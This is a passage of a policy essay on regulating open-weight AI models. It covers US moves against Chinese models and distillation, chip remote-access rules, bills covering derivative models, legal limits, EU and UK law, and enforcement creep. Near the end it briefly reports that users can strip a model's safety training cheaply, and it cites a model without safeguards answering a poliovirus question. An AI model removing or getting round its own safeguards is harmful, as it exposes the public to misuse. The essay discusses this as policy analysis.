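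Stout objects that the government was threatening open models over conduct that had little to do with openness, since fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips would be just as wrong if Moonshot had kept K3 on its own servers. He is right about the offence, but openness makes its consequences harder to limit. A court or a sanctions order can at least make a closed copy of a model harder to sell, whereas anyone can keep using a published copy whatever happens to the company that made it.

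Commentators also disagreed about whether open models harm the industry. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in more advanced models. Stout replied that customers will keep paying for the best models if they are worth the price, and that a ban would mainly protect a few American companies from competition. Ball expected the administration to create vague "regulatory risk" around Chinese models rather than ban them, which might persuade cautious companies to avoid them without any new law.

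The industry campaigned against a ban, and many American companies had an interest in preventing one. According to a CNBC report reposted on Slashdot in July, technology executives, including Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, were publicly promoting Chinese models as a way to cut costs. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou 2026).

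In October Anthropic announced that it had stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a method of extracting the model's reasoning. It had also begun to detect bulk copying, limit suspicious accounts and charge for some malicious requests. The company said these measures had cut the reasoning that users could extract by 90 to 99 percent and had led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. It put the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applied to accounts, the detector would wrongly flag fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate customers.

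Anthropic urged other developers and cloud companies to do the same, because distillers would otherwise move to less protected services. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that such defences might reduce the need for government action. The defences increase monitoring, but only of people who use closed models.

### Pressure for tighter rules in the autumn

American policy on open-weight models was contradictory by September. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's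 *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory that accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. It banned nothing, but it gave members of Congress an official finding to cite.

Two House committees had been investigating since April, when they wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) describes an inquiry into American companies that build Chinese models into their products. In the final report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compared the models to Huawei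 and ZTE telecoms equipment. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argued that AI models would be harder to remove, because people can download, alter and rename a model, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

The report also said the danger was growing. In September an American developer had found that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees said that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cited public reports that an attacker had breached several large South Korean banks using a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

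Britain's National Cyber Security Centre added to the pressure on 24 November, when it reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. The report is better evidence of growing harm than of a need to ban open models, since some attackers use closed models and most victims could have protected themselves.

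*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the House committees' 12 recommendations. These include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The committees also recommend an American initiative to develop open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product.

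A few American companies were already building alternatives to Chinese models. Reflection AI, in which the chipmaker Nvidia had invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model in October. A good American substitute would make a ban on Chinese models less costly for the companies that use them, and might weaken their opposition to it.

### The November rule on remote access to chips

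In November the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips, whose supply it could still restrict. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the new rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

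Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

- Data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries, need a licence for the chips they use.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some American-owned customers.

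*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users. Representative Michael Lawler, who had proposed a similar control in 2025, told Congress that remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the export rules.

The rule is a clear case of enforcement creep in chip controls. It was not part of the original ban on sales, officials justified it by pointing to evasion, and it imposes duties on data centres that earlier rules did not cover. But it does not restrict model weights, so a Chinese company can still publish a model and an American can still download it.

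The rule could reduce the supply of new open-weight models by making them harder to train. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, published on 25 November, reports that Chinese developers are losing access to both chips and American models' outputs. Models they have already released are unaffected.

### How far the pending bills would reach

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 is the clearest sign of possible creep. Zhou reports that it would require the Defense Department to prohibit the purchase, deployment or use of models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Huawei. The list may partly be an update, since the 2026 act already prohibited Chinese AI. The ban would also extend to derivative models, which is the larger change.

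As Zhou describes the provision, a derivative model is one substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation (rounding the weights to save memory) or merging (combining the weights of two or more models).

Suppose a company fine-tunes an Alibaba model to sort invoices, and a second company rounds the model's weights so that it runs on a laptop. A third builds the model into accounting software and offers it to the Defense Department. The department would probably have to refuse the software, even though all three companies are American and Alibaba has been paid nothing.

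Officials could sometimes trace the model to Alibaba's by comparing their weights, because fine-tuning and rounding leave many of the numbers similar. Distillation is much harder to prove because it produces a model with its own weights. Investigators would have to rely on training records or on similarities in how the two models behave.

Zhou interprets the derivative clause as a way to stop companies from avoiding the ban by renaming or lightly modifying a restricted model. If the bill's supporters argued the same, the clause would meet all three conditions for enforcement creep. But they would be anticipating evasion as much as responding to it, because the first defence ban was only months old when they drafted the new one. The dispute over K3 cannot explain the clause, because the Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) dates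 from 15 June, a month before K3's release.

The provision had not yet become law in the autumn. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a bill that the full House had passed by mid-October with a Senate version that had passed only in committee. The two chambers must agree on a single text before the president can sign it.

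H.R. 10670, the China FIREWALL Act, would cover the whole federal government. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced it on 1 October. According to Zhou, it would bar agencies from using or buying AI models developed by "foreign entities of concern", and from acquiring software that relies on them. Agencies would also have to remove such software from their systems, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules.

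An American company could therefore lose federal customers because of a free file it downloaded to build its product. The bill would put the burden on suppliers, but it is a weaker example of creep than section 1651 because no general law bars Chinese models from civilian agencies, so the rule on software would be part of the original ban. Zhou expects both measures to have a chilling effect on companies that sell to the government, some of which may stop using Chinese models altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of a product.

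A third proposal covers the most capable models from any country. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. By 14 September, the senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

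Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to be covered. The government could correct a mistaken approval of a closed model by ordering the company to withdraw it. Such an order would not be effective once a model's weights had been published, so officials would have a reason to be stricter before release with developers who planned to publish them.

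### Legal limits on banning a model file

A president would have trouble finding the authority to ban an open-weight model without a new law. Stout discusses three possible routes, each with a gap.

Adding an AI developer to the US Entity List restricts what Americans can send to it, not what they can download from it. Zhipu is already on the list, and Americans can still download its models. A listing can make it harder for a company to buy American chips and software for its next model, but it does not make the current one illegal.

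Export controls could in principle stop Americans from publishing weights, since foreigners could download them, but freely published software generally falls outside those controls. The exclusion is a regulation, so the Commerce Department could change it, as the government did for encryption in 1996 and for gun files in 2020. Even then, the new rule would mostly affect American developers, because a Chinese company that publishes its own weights from China is not exporting anything from the United States.

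The third route is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block dealings with foreign companies during a declared emergency. Congress later exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, whatever their format. In 2020 federal judges relied on this exemption to block parts of President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Stout argues that the exemption would also protect a free model file, although no court has settled whether weights count as informational materials. The developer could argue that the file is published information, while the government could reply that it is a machine whose numbers nobody reads.

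Restrictions on business have a stronger legal basis. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. The order did not punish people who kept using the software they already had. The department could try something similar with companies that charge for access to a Chinese model.

These limits apply to the president's existing powers, but Congress could pass a new law. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines if they kept distributing TikTok under Chinese ownership. A similar law could require websites such as Hugging Face to remove particular models. Opponents would argue that it restricted speech, and *Junger v. Daley* would give them some support. However, weights are more like compiled code than readable source code, and the judges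 in that case left open whether compiled code is protected.

### The European Union and China

The EU regulates open-weight models through their developers. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must normally prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open licence is exempt, but must still adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

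The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule of 2025. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though this protection does little once the weights are public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

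The EU also had to decide who is responsible for a derivative model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as a new developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit would be 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so hobbyists and most businesses stay below it. Section 1651, by contrast, would ban any model substantially derived from a restricted one, even if the alteration took little computing.

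None of these duties is enforcement creep, because they were in the original act or explain how it applies. But they give open-weight developers lighter rules that the EU could withdraw if dangerous models spread.

China promotes open-weight models abroad but may restrict the best ones. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping promised to promote Chinese open-source models and train thousands of AI practitioners in developing countries (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). Nine days earlier, AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) had reported that officials were meeting technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reports that Beijing was also considering controls on model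 weights, training data and chip designs.

The House committees noted that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, it would reduce the supply of new open-weight models more than any pending American bill would, because it controls the companies that make them.

### Britain's ban on one kind of model

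Britain has come closest to banning possession of a model file. An offence that the government proposed in its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 carries up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse. The tool can be a program or other electronic information, so a set of weights qualifies. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone has used it to make an image.

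The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for. It does not cover a general image model just because a user could remove its safeguards and produce illegal pictures, but it does cover a version fine-tuned on abuse images. This protects the many people who use image models lawfully. It also allows disputes about a model's purpose, as California's rule on machines built mainly for making guns did.

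The law initially made safety testing difficult, because a developer that checked whether its model could produce abuse images risked making them. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations run these tests. California lawmakers had to solve a similar problem, because people developing software to block printed guns need copies of the gun files.

The offence extends a long series of laws against making and possessing images of child sexual abuse. It adds people who have a tool for making such images, even if they have no images. But the government acted mainly because new software made the images much easier to produce, so the offence is closer to a response to growing harm than to enforcement creep. Ministers faced much less opposition than they would if they tried to ban general-purpose models, because very few people have a legitimate reason to possess a model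 designed to make these images.

### Growth on the five dimensions

Most of the growth so far is in what the rules cover and in duties on businesses:

| Dimension | Already in force | Proposed or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be punished | People in Britain with models made for abuse images | Importers of Chinese AI (Hawley, 2025) |
| What is covered | Chinese and Russian AI in US defence work | Derivative models; software built on Chinese models |
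| How severe the penalties are | Up to 5 years in prison in Britain; fines for developers in the EU | Up to 20 years in prison (Hawley, 2025); sanctions for distillation |
| Which third parties must police | Overseas data centres must identify some users | Federal suppliers would have to know which models their software uses |
| How far ordinary people are monitored | No general monitoring of people who run models at home | An AI bill of materials would track products, not individuals |

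The House committees want the AI bill of materials partly because nobody knows where Chinese models are in use, a reasonable concern for a hospital or a power company. Its penalties are mild, but it would make a later ban much cheaper to enforce, since officials could search the lists for a forbidden model and order companies to remove it. Volokh described the same cost-lowering slippery slope with gun registration. The lists would cover companies that sell software, but not people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

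## How far the earlier cases apply to open-weight AI

Writers on AI disagree about whether people could keep running open-weight models freely at home if governments seriously restricted them. Several argue by comparison with guns, drugs, piracy or encryption, so the earlier cases can test their claims.

### Whether enforcement has to reach home computers

Jeremy Howard gave an early version of this worry in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal for safety standards and licences for the most powerful models. He argued that weights are only numbers, so one stolen or leaked copy can spread everywhere at no cost. Controlling the training of new models would not work either, because gamers own chips that can train models and could link their machines over the internet. Howard concluded that effective enforcement would mean monitoring personal computers. He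 quoted Yo Shavit, a researcher who had studied how to monitor AI chips but called policing citizens' own computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

Howard was right about copying. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week people were sharing the weights over BitTorrent. Copying also keeps models without safeguards available. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found that people repackaged each original model of this kind an average of 2.4 times, so deleting the first upload often leaves other versions online.

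The prediction about training looks weaker. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Scott Alexander, 2026) reports that the largest successful decentralised training run was about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used specialised AI chips. A government that wants to limit training can still concentrate on data centres.

Alexander was defending Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China to control AI development. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. The chips would eventually contain software that let either country stop them from running. After 2030 large companies could no longer train new open-weight models, but nobody would search for existing ones.

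Alexander distinguishes the direct burden of a rule from the burden of enforcing it. The ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. The rules on Xanax, an addictive but legal sedative, mostly mean inspections for factories and paperwork for pharmacies, doctors and patients. Alexander expects chip rules to resemble the rules on Xanax, and to be easier to impose because fewer, larger companies make the chips.

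The comparison leaves out that patients can get Xanax legally with a prescription, so most have no reason to look for an illegal supplier. Plan A would license the chips but ban one of the things companies make with them, which is closer to how the United States treats pseudoephedrine and methamphetamine. Those controls also began with a few large companies, and ended with a logbook in every pharmacy because cooks could extract pseudoephedrine from ordinary cold tablets. Whether chip rules would spread the same way depends on whether ordinary computers can replace data-centre chips.

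Consumer devices can't yet practically be used to train leading AI models. Alexander puts the price of an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, at $40,000, and cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. But Plan A predicts a problem if production of consumer hardware approaches twice its present level, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments might then cap production, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. This would not be enforcement creep if the original agreement provided for it, but it would still extend the rules from a few factories to the laptops people buy.

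Some of Alexander's readers were alarmed by the idea of a redesign. One objected to any lock on what people can do with their own computers, and worried about the second-hand server hardware that enthusiasts run at home. Others doubted that such a chip was possible. Graphics and AI both consist largely of adding and multiplying tables of numbers, so a chip that was bad at one would tend to be bad at the other, unless it monitored what its owner was computing. Another reader predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal limit, and that officials would then widen the definition until it covered almost every computer. Defenders of the plan replied that AI chips are specialised enough to recognise from their specifications, and that using graphics cards instead would make training about ten times as expensive.

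Nvidia's history gives the sceptics some support. In 2021 the company sold graphics cards that ran at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners could bypass it on the others. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance limits, and Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers. A year later the government changed the limits to cover those versions. The new limits also applied to exports of the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, but not to its domestic sale.

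### What a ban on hosts could achieve

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that a ban could be fairly effective without controls on home computers. He thinks a general ban on open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but wants the government to test them and ban any that fail. People would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. He argues that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people evade the bans, and that a model available only illegally would lose its appeal for ordinary companies and users.

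The copyright evidence supports MacCarthy's view of casual users. Blocking one pirate site in Britain achieved little, but blocking dozens reduced piracy. Gun bans are a looser comparison because most guns come from factories. A 3D-printed gun is a much closer parallel to an open-weight model, but there is no evidence yet on blocking for printed guns.

MacCarthy also underestimates how easily people could get a banned model. They could download it through BitTorrent or from a foreign website, and they could run a small model without any cloud company. The government would then have to tolerate the leak or give orders to more companies, as French courts did when they moved from internet providers to DNS services and then to VPNs. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run their own models, reports that some members saw releasing weights as a way to obstruct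 future laws, because "enforcement becomes pointless" afterwards. Philip Zimmermann rushed to release PGP in 1991 for a similar reason.

MacCarthy thinks the real enforcement problem is abroad, with companies and customers that American law can't easily reach. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow, technical risks, and notes that the two countries already work together against child-abuse networks and online scam centres. He would also require safety tests for access to the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to accept the tests.

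### Use that moves out of sight

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction may make AI harder to supervise without making it much safer, and predicts that people who lose legal access will turn to informal copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips. US authorities broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $40,000 each, that would be about 4,000 chips, which is a serious leak but far fewer than the roughly 20,000 a developer would have needed to reach the 2025 US threshold in two months.

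Gomes also cites a survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is weaker evidence, because those tools include closed services such as ChatGPT. The survey shows that employees get around workplace bans, but it is little help in predicting what would follow a legal ban on open weights.

The history of methamphetamine supports Gomes better, since controls on ingredients helped shift production to Mexico. The shift also made American homes safer, however. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and argues more narrowly that people need a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. Streaming did something similar for music. Gomes concedes that such an alternative won't attract people who are trying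 to avoid supervision.

### The trouble with a single chokepoint

Escalation is central to the case against "nonproliferation", the attempt to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that this approach is brittle because it relies on one chokepoint, the companies that develop the models. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the leading companies delays the spread by a few months at most. For a longer delay, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, and then access to capable closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop. If supporters can't, the two expect demands for restrictions to keep growing as AI improves.

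Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, meaning defences that work wherever an attack comes from. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people who report software flaws, and help schools, hospitals and power companies test their own networks. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little of this, partly because many agencies would have to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They fear that neglecting these defences now will lead to more burdensome and less effective measures later.

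The earlier cases support this only in part. When controls at one stage failed to stop methamphetamine or pirated sport, governments and courts extended them to the next stage. But Kapoor and Narayanan also cite encryption, where the chokepoint failed and the government retreated. A government whose controls fail must choose between extending them and retreating, and organised opposition can decide the outcome. Restrictions and defences can also work together. Central banks put better security features on banknotes while manufacturers fitted copiers with checks, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can be useful if defenders use the time to prepare.

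### How AI models differ from guns, drugs and songs

Very few organisations can train a strong model, so open-weight AI has a narrower chokepoint than printed guns or pirated music. But much of the supply comes from abroad. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, and that developers had made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alexander thinks an American ban on providing Chinese models would be fairly ineffective, but a Chinese ban on producing them would work. In the 1990s, encryption products came from dozens of foreign countries, far too many for any agreement. Most of the best open-weight models now come from the United States and China, so an agreement between the two could control most of the new supply.

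The largest models also need expensive hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the risk of misuse is therefore concentrated among well-resourced people and groups. That gives cloud companies a useful role, but perhaps not for long. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models for a single consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less.

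The methamphetamine shortage of 1995 was possible because users consume the drug, so a break in supply soon empties the market. Models can be copied perfectly and aren't used up, but they do become outdated. An attacker with last year's model may face defenders who have this year's, so stopping new releases could gradually make cyberattacks less effective. It would do less to reduce the threat from biological weapons, because a model that can generate instructions for making a dangerous virus will still be able to do so in ten years.

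A very small number of people might do great harm with such a model. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit group, asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and received an answer. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

Partial suppression could do very little or a great deal to prevent a disaster such as a pandemic, depending on how likely each attempt is to succeed. Imagine that 1,000 people would each try to cause a disaster, and that a ban stops 900 of them. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, the ban reduces the chance of at least one disaster from almost 100% to 63%. If every attempt has a 0.01% chance, the ban reduces it from about 10% to 1%. The real benefit would probably be smaller in both cases, since people who get round a ban tend to be more capable. With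 fraud or fake sexual images, the harm is spread over many offenders, so stopping most of them prevents most of it. Copyright blocking and gun-kit rules are therefore reasonable guides to that kind of harm but poor guides to a pandemic.

### An illustration: who a $1 million rule would cover

Falling prices can change whom a rule covers, even if nobody amends it. As an illustration, suppose that a law applies to anyone with $1 million of AI hardware. Its reach after two years depends on what exactly the law counts:

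| The law covers anyone who has | Cost of the hardware at the start | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware worth $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| The computing power that $1 million bought at the start | $1 million | $490,000 |
| Hardware that can do what a $1 million system did at the start | $1 million | About $5,900 |

The $490,000 figure assumes that chip prices fall by 30% a year, the rate Alexander uses, for two years ($1 million × 0.7 × 0.7). Data from Epoch AI show a similar rate. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year, so the price of a given amount of performance has fallen by about a third a year.

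The $5,900 figure assumes that the cost of a given capability falls 13-fold a year for two years ($1 million ÷ 13 ÷ 13). The rate comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for Epoch AI. The research tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

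The chip rate measures the price of a fixed amount of calculation. The capability rate measures the price of a fixed quality of answer, so it also reflects better training methods, smaller models that do the same work, and competition between companies.

It is also a price for using a model, while the imaginary law concerns owning machines. The $5,900 figure holds only if the hardware a person needs gets cheaper as fast as a model's answers do, which may be too optimistic, since a model still has to fit in memory. Roodman and Bye add that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real costs and that the decline slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate throughout, the $1 million would fall to about $45,000.

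Hardware can also become more expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months, and Hively's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) linked the increase to a shortage of memory chips.

If prices fall as in the illustration, a law with a dollar limit would still cover large companies, but people below the limit could soon get the capability that worried legislators. A law with a limit on computing power would gradually cover more universities and small businesses. A law based on capability could cover a hobbyist with one good workstation after two years. None of this would be enforcement creep, because it would follow from the original text. Creep would begin if people bought cheaper machines to stay below the dollar limit and legislators lowered it in response.

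### Three possible courses

Controls could stay limited to companies rather than extend to users. The closest precedent is the protection of banknotes. Manufacturers have built checks into copiers and software for about thirty years, and governments have created no new offences for printer owners. For AI, this approach would require most producers of strong models to cooperate, including the Chinese ones. Officials would also have to accept that old models will remain in circulation.

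Part of the industry wants controls of this kind. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed tighter export controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of models, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones. The firm finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. New laws that give duties to developers and cloud companies without making it a crime to have a model would be a sign that controls are staying on companies. So would a decision by Beijing to limit what its own companies publish. A wider gap between the leading models and those that run on home computers would also help, because officials would have less reason to care about what people do at home.

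Controls could instead extend to hardware and users, as they did with methamphetamine ingredients and gun files. The most likely trigger is a serious attack that investigators trace to a downloaded model, especially if the attacker had evaded an existing restriction. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that it is hard to track how people use open-weight models, so investigators may struggle to prove such a link. One or two well-publicised cases might then have more influence than statistics.

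An early sign of enforcement creep would be an order for Hugging Face to remove a model, followed by orders to VPN companies because people were still downloading it. Other early signs would be identity checks on people who rent small amounts of computing power and limits on domestic sales of gaming graphics cards, rather than exports. The clearest sign would be a law against possessing a general-purpose model, which would go well beyond Britain's present offence.

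The restrictions could also lapse, as the export controls on encryption did. That would become more likely if many American businesses came to depend on open-weight models and if an appeals court decided that publishing weights is protected speech. One government has already abandoned its predecessor's rule on exporting closed weights. The next signs will be whether Congress drops the clause on derivative models from the final defence bill and whether the threatened sanctions over distillation are imposed.

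Less hopefully, restrictions could become irrelevant because companies stop publishing their best models. The most recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and Alexander doubts that companies will give away models that cost $10 billion. If they don't, a ban will have little left to suppress except older models.

A government could also combine these courses by ignoring small models and keeping strict rules for the companies that train the largest ones, much as the EU does now.

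### Drafting choices that limit spread

An expiry date makes legislators vote again if they want to keep a rule. In the earlier voting example, a strict ban survived because something obstructed its repeal. If the ban expired, the hardliners would need a majority to choose it over no ban at all, and they would lose that vote.

Expiry dates make it easier to drop a rule, but they don't stop legislators from keeping one they still want. In 1994, Congress banned certain semi-automatic guns for ten years, and it let the ban expire in 2004. But it has repeatedly renewed a 1988 ban on guns that metal detectors can't find. In 2013, a few months after the Liberator appeared, some senators wanted to require permanent metal parts in plastic guns, but Congress extended the 1988 law without adding this requirement. The EU also extended its temporary law on scanning messages beyond its original term.

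An intent requirement limits punishment to people who mean to do harm or knowingly help someone else do it. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have banned posting any bomb-making instructions online. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Canada's law on gun files has a similar limit.

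Offenders can exploit a requirement to prove intent. The 1986 rule on chemical lookalikes applied only to substances that sellers meant for human consumption, so sellers of synthetic cannabis printed "not for human consumption" on the packets. In 2012 Congress banned whole groups of these chemicals, whatever the seller intended. An AI law that required proof of harmful intent would protect hobbyists, but a few failed prosecutions could create similar pressure to drop the requirement.

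Legislators can also exempt individuals. Drinkers stayed exempt from the federal alcohol ban until its repeal, but New Jersey's protection for people who merely had gun files lasted less than eight years. While enforcing the alcohol ban, police searched cars and tapped telephones to catch sellers, so an exemption from punishment doesn't protect people from monitoring unless the law separately says it does.

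Controls built into chips need a different safeguard, because whoever operates them can use them for other purposes. Gomes warns that governments could use them to watch legitimate research or shut down a competitor. The paper recommends that no single government or company be able to switch off a chip, and that every use of the controls be recorded in a log that outsiders can audit. Nuclear weapons have locks that need more than one authorised person, but nobody has tried a similar arrangement for AI chips across several countries.

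Raising a rule's threshold as technology improves can keep the rule from covering ordinary equipment. In 1999 Apple's new Power Mac G4 exceeded a performance limit in American export rules, and Apple ran advertisements joking that the government had classified a home computer as a weapon. The government raised the limit several times over the next few years, but Congress had imposed a six-month wait before each increase, so the limit lagged behind improvements in computers. Governments can also tighten thresholds, as Congress did when it repeatedly lowered the limit on buying pseudoephedrine.

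A threshold based on the computing power used in training also misses one of the main dangers of open-weight models, which is that users can remove their safety training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this with ten examples for less than $0.20. A limit low enough to catch that would cover nearly everyone who adapts a model. The American rule of January 2025 had a more flexible test, which compared closed models with the best open-weight one, but the government dropped the rule within four months.
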